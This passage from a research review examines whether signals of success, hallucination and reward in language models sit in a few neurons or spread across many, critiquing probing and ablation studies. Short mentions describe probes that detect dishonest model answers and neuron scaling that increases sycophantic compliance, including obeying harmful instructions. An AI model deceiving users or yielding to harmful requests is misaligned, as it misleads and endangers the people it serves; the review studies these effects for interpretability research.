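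Redundancy also depends on width. A ResNet50 with only eight coordinates in this layer needed more than 90% of them, which means all eight. Training methods that discourage coordinates from relying on one another barely changed redundancy, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that any wide enough layer will have it. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in layers of 512 and 1,024 units, a large enough random chunk does about as well as a whole network of the same width as the chunk.

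Random coordinates also did better than random projections, in which each new number is a random weighted sum of all the coordinates. The two would do equally well if the coordinate axes were no different from other directions, so the axes matter in these image models, even though the information is spread widely among the coordinates.

Nanda and colleagues also compared random coordinates with designated ones. They used a ResNet50 trained so that its first 8 coordinates would work well on their own, as would its first 16, its first 32 and so on. These designated coordinates did better when very few were used, but random coordinates from the same network soon matched them as the number grew.

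### A few neurons that detect hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to its layer's whole output, averaged over the tokens that state the answer. They then used a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to select the neurons.

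Gao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. They tested both kinds of classifier on new answers, half true and half hallucinated, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The test sets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about invented things). The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent, first with random neurons and then with chosen ones.

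| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
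| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

The chosen neurons scored more than 10 points higher than random ones in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The sets were very small, with about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 35 in Gemma-3-4B and 160 in Mistral-7B. The chosen neurons scored lower than random ones only in Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they also did worse than guessing.

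On TriviaQA, the random neurons averaged 62% accuracy, against 79% for the chosen ones. These accuracies would correspond to AUCs of 0.67 and 0.87 if the scores followed equal-covariance Gaussian distributions. If the code were purely concentrated or purely spread out, so few random neurons out of hundreds of thousands would score about 50%. Many neurons therefore carry some of the signal, and the chosen ones carry it better.

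The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Gao and colleagues also trained on tokens outside the answer and labeled them all as not hallucinated, so only a quarter of the training examples were positive. If the random classifiers had the same training examples, they would have learned to rarely predict hallucination, and their accuracy on a balanced test would have been close to 50% even if they ranked the answers fairly well, a problem that using AUC would have avoided.

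### Whether the chosen neurons are special

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B and its medical version in a replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons out of 348,160 gave an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.97 on BioASQ and four gave 0.63 on NQ-Open. They did not test random neurons as predictors, but they checked whether the chosen ones had substitutes, and found that 19 of 22 chosen neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set.

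The list also changed with the training sample and the method. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA training data, two lists of about ten neurons typically had six in common. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, only one of the ten neurons remained in the top ten. The lists for NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, so different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal.

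That signal does not always generalize. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers of this kind on five models and six domains, including trivia, law, finance and computer code. The average AUC was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so its ranking was mostly backwards. Gao and colleagues had found good transfer from trivia to biomedical questions, but both involve recalling facts. Vaddi and Vaddi's domains also change the task, for example to judging the sentiment of financial news. These neurons therefore seem unlikely to provide a general estimate of whether the model will succeed.

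### Random sets that catch up

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of neurons in a linear probe. They gave about 21,000 medical questions from four datasets to three 7-billion-parameter medical models and a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each model, they recorded activations just as the answer began, from the layer that predicted hallucination best. These layers have 11,008 or 14,336 MLP neurons, depending on the model. The researchers ranked the neurons by individual AUC, then compared probes on the top $k$ neurons with probes on $k$ random ones.

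The chosen neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, or 2% to 3% of the layer, random sets did as well. The table gives AUCs for the whole layer, the best probe and 500 random neurons. The last column, calculated from the hallucination rates that Vankadaru and colleagues report, gives the AUC of a forecaster who knows only which dataset a question comes from and that dataset's hallucination rate.

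| Model | Whole layer | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Probes on random sets of 500 neurons did better than the probe on the whole layer in every model. The whole-layer probe probably overfit, because it had to learn up to 14,336 weights from about 17,000 training questions.

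Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed, redundant and low-dimensional. The single direction along which the activations vary most gives an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 by itself. Their comparison of the last prompt token with the first answer token is consistent with a redundant code. The two lists of the 50 best neurons had at most about three in common, although the overall activation patterns were very similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

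However, the last column of the table weakens this conclusion. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% of the questions in one dataset and on under 5% of those in another, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the dataset. For PMC-LLaMA, the dataset alone predicts almost as well as the probe. Many neurons probably respond to the format of a question, so some of the redundancy may be in information about format rather than about hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides better evidence because its probe predicts far better than the dataset alone. Repeating the comparison within each dataset would settle whether the redundancy is in information about hallucination.

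### How far the two studies conflict

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Gao and colleagues' sets of nine and 35 neurons are in the size range where Vankadaru and colleagues also found that chosen neurons outperform random ones. The results do differ for Mistral-7B, where 160 chosen neurons scored 17 points higher than 160 random ones on TriviaQA, while in the medical study chosen and random sets of that size performed almost equally well.

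The random sets in the two studies differed in how hard they were to beat. Gao and colleagues drew neurons from the whole network, about five per layer for Mistral-7B, and many of those layers may contain little information about hallucination. Vankadaru and colleagues drew them all from the most informative layer. The first study also measured neurons during the answer itself, while the second measured them as the answer began. A fairer test would draw as many random neurons from each layer as there are chosen ones.

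Both patterns can come from a single code. Suppose that in the redundant code from the earlier example, only 36 coordinates have a private noise variance of 4 and all the others have a variance of 100. The best 36 coordinates then have an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a random 36. With 300 coordinates, the best set still has 0.79 and a random one has 0.77. The 36 quieter coordinates are worth finding because they carry the signal with less noise, but the other coordinates carry it too.

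Other studies support this mixed picture, which does not seem to be specific to reward. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, predicted hallucination from MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. Random sets of neurons were competitive with chosen ones when the sets were large, but choosing helped when they were very small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for predicting whether a sentence is grammatical. About ten chosen neurons worked well, and the advantage of chosen neurons over random ones grew as the sets shrank.

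*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports a stricter test, which removes the chosen neurons, on probes that detect machine-written text from 9,216 neurons. For five of the six text generators, replacing the 53 to 92 chosen neurons with their average values hurt accuracy no more than replacing random ones. For the sixth, replacing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random ones.

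Redundancy can also exist inside a small group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model write "an" before a vowel. A few of the others can replace even the strongest one.

### Correct answers activate fewer neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, sampled 64 answers to each problem and counted how many different MLP neurons were active at some point in each answer. On competition mathematics, correct answers activated substantially fewer neurons than incorrect ones, a kind of sparsity that has little to do with small sets of coordinates.

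The number of active neurons can be used to choose among a model's answers without knowing which are right. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 60 AIME problems, picking the answer with the fewest active neurons gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for an average answer and 86.7% for a majority vote. Counting over only the first 32 tokens still gave 80.0%, so the gain is not only due to wrong answers being longer. The method was less reliable on programming tasks. On HumanEval, the same model scored 92.7% with it and 96.0% on average without it.

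For each token, Chen and colleagues treat roughly the 500 neurons that contribute most to that token's score as active. The number of active neurons per token is therefore nearly fixed, so a low total of distinct active neurons across tokens means the model keeps using the same ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model switches strategies more often in failed attempts.

The total number of active neurons helps predict success, but it depends on neurons throughout the network. Suppose a model has 350,000 MLP neurons, and a correct answer activates 8% of them while an incorrect one activates 10%. A random sample of 36 neurons would include on average 2.9 active ones for the correct answer and 3.6 for the incorrect one, a difference much smaller than the chance variation between samples. A random sample of several thousand would show the difference clearly. In this respect, the count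 behaves more like a spread code than a concentrated one.

### Selection bias

The best of many coordinates can appear to predict the outcome even when none of them does. Suppose all 3,584 coordinates are noise and a researcher has 400 problems, half of them solved. The correlation between one coordinate and the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. The largest of 3,584 such correlations is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero, or 0.19.

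Combining the best 36 coordinates makes this bias much worse. On the same 400 problems, a linear probe on them would have an AUC of about 0.89, while a probe on 36 random noise coordinates would have about 0.66. On new problems, both probes would have an AUC of 0.50. Comparing chosen with random sets therefore doesn't remove the bias, and neither does cross-validating the probe if the researcher has already used all 400 problems to choose the coordinates.

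Gao and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing neurons using one set of TriviaQA answers, then testing them on new answers and three other datasets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose neurons using one dataset, then trained and tested their probes on two others. Cavus and colleagues also scored their classifiers on held-out questions, as did Vaddi and Vaddi. Nanda and colleagues used random subsets, which involve no selection.

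Vankadaru and colleagues cross-validated their probes but don't say whether they ranked the neurons again within each fold. This hardly matters with 21,000 questions, because the best of 14,336 noise neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.03. Any bias would also favor the chosen neurons, so it can't explain why random ones caught up.

Xu and colleagues ranked coordinates using a probe's training data and scored them on validation problems, which is sound. Their comparison with other methods is less clear. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, their value neurons had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole activation and 0.62 for question length. But they measured the 0.67 at the "optimal pruning ratio", which may keep far more than 1% of the coordinates. If they picked that ratio using the same problems they scored on, 0.67 is also slightly too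 high.

The paper's best evidence that the chosen coordinates aren't arbitrary is that the lists from GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC (a set of science questions) overlap much more than chance would predict, especially among the highest-ranked coordinates. This probably isn't just because some coordinates have large values on every dataset, since a probe trained to predict the next token selected almost entirely different ones. The overlap shows that the ranking is consistent, but not how much better the top 36 coordinates predict success than 36 random ones.

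## What happens when the coordinates are removed

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the coordinates their probe ranked highest. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, the reinforcement-trained model that normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. They set the top 1% of coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in one layer at a time during inference and measured accuracy again. They then did the same with random coordinates.

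| Layer | MATH500 accuracy without the chosen 1% | MATH500 accuracy without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Each accuracy was measured on 500 problems, so its standard error is about two points or less. Removing random coordinates therefore had no detectable effect, while removing the chosen ones lowered accuracy by between 38 and 74 points.

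The chosen coordinates clearly matter for solving mathematics problems, but not necessarily because they hold an estimate of success. Similarly, disconnecting a car's battery turns off the fuel gauge and stops the engine, even though the engine doesn't need the gauge.

These layers come early in the network, which gives some reason for doubt. The residual stream is a running total, so zeroing a coordinate at layer 2 erases everything the network has written there so far, and all 26 later layers work from the altered total. At this stage, much of the activation probably still describes the words of the problem, which every later computation needs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers generally predict success poorly, so one would not look here first for a value estimate.

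### Controls in four layers and in one

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, compared removing the chosen coordinates only with removing random ones. This left open the possibility that removing any coordinates that are important for something would do as much damage. Xu and colleagues therefore added controls in the latest version. Three of them cover layers 2 to 5 and select coordinates by other criteria: a probe trained to predict the next token, the size of the weights, and Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input.

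The next-token probe's list overlapped with the value list by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% by chance. If overlap means the number of shared coordinates divided by the number on either list, as elsewhere in the paper, the lists shared about one coordinate for every two layers. The value coordinates are therefore not simply the ones from which a probe can best read the next token. They could still be essential for generating text, because later layers may need different coordinates from those that let a probe read the next token at layer 2.

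The other four controls target known kinds of extreme or unusually influential values, and Xu and colleagues ran them only in layer 2. Super weights are single weights whose removal can badly damage a model. Rogue dimensions are coordinates so large that they dominate measures of similarity between activations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Removed in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
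| Nothing | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Massive activations | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| Super weights | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Attention sinks | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Value coordinates | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

Only the rogue dimensions had a substantial effect, and on the two mathematics sets it was about a quarter as large as the effect of the value coordinates. This is fairly good evidence that known outliers don't explain most of the damage in layer 2.

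The evidence is weaker for the other layers, where the damage was greater. Shi and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B first appear in layer 7 and attention sinks in layer 8. If Qwen2.5-7B also develops them after layer 2, two of the controls had little to remove. The controls may also have removed fewer coordinates, since models typically have four or fewer massive activations.

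### Collapse without reward

A few units can be indispensable to a network without having anything to do with reward. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model's ability to predict text. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

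In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000. The increase of 20 orders of magnitude cited in the abstract comes from a smaller model, Gemma-7B. Accuracy fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, including MATH (from 31%) and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (from 24%). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model Xu and colleagues used, collapsed when ten of its neurons were zeroed.

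This search for critical neurons used no information about right and wrong answers. Most of the neurons it found were near the start or end of the network, in the last step of the MLP block, which writes to the residual stream. Removing neurons can evidently cause catastrophic loss simply because the network is fragile in general.

These results also make the controls in the reward study less reassuring, because a control that removes the neurons with the largest activations can miss the neurons that matter most. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations, and perplexity rose only modestly.

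Random controls can miss critical neurons too, because the neurons may matter only as a group. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. If a model collapsed only when three particular coordinates in a layer were all missing, removing 36 coordinates at random would cause the collapse about once in a million draws.

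Critical neurons are also stable. Qin and colleagues found the same ones with every input text longer than about ten tokens, and again after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report similar stability for value coordinates. On average over layers 2 to 4, the lists for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its reinforcement-trained version share about 16 of 36 coordinates, compared with 0.4 by chance. This overlap could mean that pretraining had already created a reward system, or that the probe picked out coordinates the whole network depends on. Running the noise-based search on the same model and comparing its list with the probe's would help distinguish these explanations.

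### Long derivations and short answers

Models with their critical neurons removed lost all their abilities, including factual recall. Removing the value coordinates in layer 2 was more selective. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.2 points, but accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by 3.6 points, so the model could evidently still understand and answer questions.

Xu and colleagues tested this contrast only in layer 2, where MATH500 accuracy fell least. Removing the coordinates in layer 5 cut accuracy to 1.2%, and the model may have lost the ability to write coherent text at all. Measuring its perplexity on ordinary text would show whether it had.

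Even in layer 2, the contrast doesn't show that the coordinates are specific to reasoning, because mild, general damage can cause an error at any step of a long derivation. Suppose a word problem takes ten steps, the chance of error is the same at each step, and any error ruins the answer. An accuracy of 93.0% then means that each step is right 99.3% of the time, and an accuracy of 52.8% means that each is right 93.8% of the time. The same damage would lower a score of 30% on one-step factual questions only to about 28%. It would not explain the rise on PopQA.

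The results on the other benchmarks fit this explanation. Removing the coordinates in layer 2 reduced accuracy by 51% of its original value on MATH500, 43% on GSM8K and 19% on ARC. MATH500's competition problems usually need the longest solutions and ARC's multiple-choice questions the shortest, although lucky guesses also raise the ARC score.

The PopQA result also fits poorly with the idea of a general reward system. Whether a model answers a factual question correctly is as much a binary reward as whether it solves an equation, and probes can predict both. If the model relied on these coordinates to estimate its success at any task, removing them might have hurt its factual answers too. Perhaps it didn't because recalling a fact requires no such estimate, or because the coordinates, which Xu and colleagues chose using mathematics problems, track success only in mathematics.

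A fairer comparison would test reasoning separately from output length. Researchers could remove the coordinates, then give the model arithmetic problems with one-token answers and long passages to copy or translate. If the model failed at the arithmetic but still copied and translated well, errors compounding over a long output could not explain the failures.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Setting a coordinate to zero removes its information, but it can also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The coordinate in the earlier example averages 52 among successes and 50 among failures, with a standard deviation of 2, so zeroing it moves it by about 25 standard deviations. Mean ablation, which sets it to 51 on every problem, removes the same information about success but keeps the coordinate within its normal range. If accuracy collapsed after zeroing but not after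 mean ablation, the cause would be the displacement rather than the lost information.

The two methods are almost the same for a coordinate whose values are already centered near zero, so the choice matters most for outlier coordinates. Macocco and colleagues linked such coordinates in the last layer to predicting frequent words. Removing one could therefore disrupt a model's writing even if that coordinate doesn't encode a forecast of success.

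Zeroing a large coordinate also changes all the others, because Qwen2.5 models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size before each block. If 36 coordinates supplied three-quarters of the activation's squared length, zeroing them would halve its length, and the normalization step would double every remaining coordinate. A random set of 36 coordinates supplies 1% of the squared length on average, and zeroing them would enlarge the others by only half a percent.

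A more careful method than mean ablation is to replace the values of all 36 coordinates with those from another problem chosen at random. The coordinates then keep their usual range and remain consistent with one another, but no longer contain information about the current problem. A fall in accuracy would show that the model needs some of that information, but not that it needs an estimate of success, since the same coordinates may also encode the problem's topic or its numbers.

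A second ablation by Xu and colleagues is even harder to interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the model, they studied coordinate 1,517 of layer 5, one of a group they call "dopamine neurons" because their activity appears to follow the TD error. Zeroing the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers moved the peaks and troughs of its activity to different places in the answer, while zeroing a random 20% left the curve largely unchanged. But 20% of a layer is about a thousand coordinates, and removing 1% can ruin the smaller model's mathematics, so removing 20% would probably disturb most coordinates in later layers. To establish a special link between the value coordinates and coordinate 1,517, one would have to show that it changed more than its neighbors did.

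### How the authors revised their claims

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues concluded that value neurons are "critical for reasoning". In the latest version, they call the intervention evidence preliminary and leave two possible confounds for future work: large activation magnitudes and the stability of the probe across rollouts (sampled answers). They are less cautious in the abstract, where they still write of "causal evidence", and in the conclusion, where they use the word "confirm".

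The probe may be unstable because Xu and colleagues sample one answer per problem, at a temperature that leaves the outcome partly to chance. A second round of answers would produce different labels, a somewhat different probe, and perhaps a different list of 36 coordinates. Researchers could repeat the ablation with several such lists. If removing the coordinates on one list ruined the model and removing those on another, equally predictive list did not, the ability to predict success would not explain the damage.

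Where Xu and colleagues name these confounds, they also thank Nell Watson for an "independent pre-registered replication", meaning that Watson committed to an analysis plan before seeing the results. They write that the replication provided valuable insights and improved their understanding of their results. They don't say there whether Watson's findings agreed with theirs, so the acknowledgment isn't evidence for or against their results.

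### Interventions on hallucination neurons

Two of the studies of hallucination neurons also tried to change the model's behavior, with very different results. Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons whose activity their classifier associated with false answers, multiplying that activity by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), following misleading text in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions.

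Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the full range. The rise was not always steady, and Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal features outside their normal distribution.

A graded change in both directions is better causal evidence than a collapse, because general damage is unlikely to reduce compliance at one end of the scale and increase it at the other. But Gao and colleagues chose the neurons because they predicted false answers to trivia questions, and the behavior that changed was compliance. They argue that hallucination is one form of a wider tendency to give users what they ask for. Vankadaru and colleagues point out that the study's strongest causal result is therefore about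 over-compliance, not factual error. Coordinates that predict success might similarly control something correlated with success, such as how carefully the model works.

Vankadaru and colleagues tested factual hallucination in the same four models, where their probes had reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86. At a single layer, they steered the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. In separate tests, they steered along the direction in which activations varied most and along the average difference between activations for hallucinated and correct answers. Steering the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have had no advantage. Stronger steering didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely.

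None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering over the controls. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting one because they included so few hallucinations. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated on only 89 of 4,992 questions, which leaves about 18 hallucinations in the fifth of the data set aside for testing. The researchers consider the null result most reliable on the datasets with more hallucinations.

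The models may still use the signal despite the null result. If the code is redundant, steering a few dozen of many copies hardly changes the total, and later layers can use the rest. The null result does show that a high AUC doesn't reliably predict the effect of an intervention.

The units also differ from those in the reward study. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes one term from what its layer adds to the residual stream, while zeroing a residual-stream coordinate removes everything that earlier layers added to that coordinate. Much larger effects from removing residual-stream coordinates are therefore unsurprising, whatever the coordinates contain.

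### Changing the estimate without changing the competence

Ablating the 36 coordinates removes any estimate of success along with everything else they encode. To test whether the model uses the estimate, a researcher would have to change it without affecting the model's competence, then see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Xu and colleagues propose a test close to this one, in which the coordinates are steered and the effect is measured on both the probe's forecasts and the model's performance.

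A researcher could use the probe to choose how to change the 36 coordinates. Small changes in one direction alter the probe's forecast fastest, while small changes in the 35 directions perpendicular to it leave the forecast almost unchanged. The researcher could move the coordinates along the first direction until the forecast fell from 0.6 to 0.3, keeping each coordinate within its normal range, and then make changes of the same size along the others. Only the first change would alter the forecast substantially.

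However, the network may not use the probe's direction. In the earlier example of coordinates A and B, success does not shift B, and the best probe gives B a large weight only because this cancels A's noise. The researcher should therefore also try moving the coordinates along the average difference between successes and failures.

The behavior measured should depend on the model's estimate but not on its mathematical ability. One option is to let the model bet, either attempting a problem for 1 point if it is right or passing for a guaranteed 0.5. A model that uses its estimate should attempt the problem when the estimate is 0.6 and pass when it is 0.3. Another option is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 before it starts, as Xu and colleagues do as a baseline for their probe. The researcher would also give the model the same problems without the option to pass, to check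 that its competence has not changed.

The model might pass more often after the researcher lowers the estimate and less often after they raise it, but solve as many problems as before when it has to answer. If changes along the other directions have no such effect, this would be strong evidence that the model uses the coordinates as an estimate of its own success. If accuracy falls whichever way the coordinates are moved, they would matter for some other reason. If nothing changes, the model may not use the estimate, or may get the same information from other coordinates.

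## Sparsity among MLP neurons and learned features

Xu and colleagues looked for a small set of residual-stream coordinates, but researchers can also describe the same layer in other ways, mainly by its MLP neurons or by the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A set that is small in one description may be large in another. The table gives the number of coordinates, neurons and features per layer for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with the SAEs used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

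| List | Entries per layer | Entries in all 26 layers | 1% of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 2,304 | 59,904 | 23 |
| MLP neurons | 9,216 | 239,616 | 92 |
| SAE features | 16,384 | 425,984 | 164 |

The network computes its MLP neurons from the residual stream at the same token, and an SAE computes its features from the activation. By the data-processing inequality, these longer lists of neurons or features therefore contain no more information about success than the vectors they are computed from. But like a rotation, they can rearrange the information so that a predictor needs fewer entries.

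### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a frozen model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Its encoder turns the 3,584 coordinates into 14,336 scores, one per feature. A sparsity rule keeps at most the 64 largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction in the residual stream and adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its score. Leaving out one bias term, this is

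$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_{64}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(h-\mu)+b)\big), \qquad \hat h = \mu + Dz$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Other SAEs leave the number of active features free and add an L1 penalty on the scores to the loss. Training uses no labels, so nothing in it favors features related to reward.

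For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has two nonzero coordinates, but it is five times the third direction, so one active feature can describe it.

### Probes on k features

Gurnee and colleagues introduced k-sparse probing for MLP neurons in 2023. For each of several values of $k$, they choose $k$ neurons and fit a new probe, then compare accuracy across the values. High accuracy at $k=1$ means that one neuron is nearly enough, while a slow rise in accuracy as $k$ increases means that the information is spread over many neurons.

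"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used probes restricted to small numbers of neurons to look for more than 100 yes-or-no properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent phrases such as "social security" with combinations of neurons that also respond to unrelated phrases. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Representations became sparser on average as models grew, but many properties showed no such trend. The properties did not include whether the model itself was succeeding.

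They also warn that the negative examples determine what a probe finds. If a dataset contrasts politicians with random words, a neuron that responds to any person will look like a politician neuron. Similarly, if most of a model's failures are geometry problems, a neuron that responds to geometry will look like a value neuron.

Delisle and Tan applied k-sparse probing to SAE features on four text-classification tasks about sentiment, news topics and emotions. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Guessing would give roughly 35%.

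| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | 20 random features | All coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 86.4 |

A probe on 20 chosen features achieves most of the accuracy of a probe on all coordinates, and it beats a probe on 20 random features by about 30 points. But random sets are a weaker control for SAE features than for coordinates. At most 64 of the 14,336 features in the Qwen dictionary are active at any token, so a random 20 include fewer than 0.1 active features per token on average. The random probe therefore receives almost no input, even if many other features carry the same information. Removing the chosen 20 and training a new probe on the rest would better test whether other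 features carry that information.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features matched the concepts a model works with, a probe on a few of them might need less data and be harder to mislead than a probe on the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks included identifying front-page headlines and, closer to a binary reward, judging whether a given answer to a science question is true.

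The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. For each task, features were ranked by the difference in their mean activation between the two classes, and a linear classifier was fitted to the top 16 or 128. AUC rose with the number of features kept but depended little on dictionary size.

For each task they then picked the method with the best validation score, first from five kinds of ordinary probe and then from those five plus the SAE probes. They picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also brought no average benefit when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabeled.

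An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think this may have come from a weak baseline. Their SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets when the SAE probes used the whole text and the ordinary probes used only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text.

SAE features can also be narrower than they look. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. A feature that predicts success on English word problems might also be less accurate on translated ones.

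Another difficulty is that one of the two outcomes may be rare. For example, a model that solves 93% of GSM8K provides few failures to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared linear, SAE, attention and cosine-similarity probes trained with very few positive examples to detect spam or to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds of negative ones instead of balancing the classes raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

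The SAE probes used 1,024 features, or 6% of the dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. This number was chosen because improvements in earlier tests had tapered off only at around 512 features. The experiment therefore compares kinds of probe but does not test whether a few features are enough.

### Feedback signals and TD errors

Two studies have used SAEs to look for reward signals. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on human feedback and tried to recover that feedback from the models' activations. They trained SAEs on the five MLP layers that fine-tuning had changed most and fed the SAE outputs from all five layers to a probe.

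For models trained to be helpful or toxic, the probe distinguished favored from disfavored texts with at least 99.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the models had learned the feedback, because another language model had rewritten the texts to be clearly good or bad. A probe might also distinguish them using the activations of a model without feedback training.

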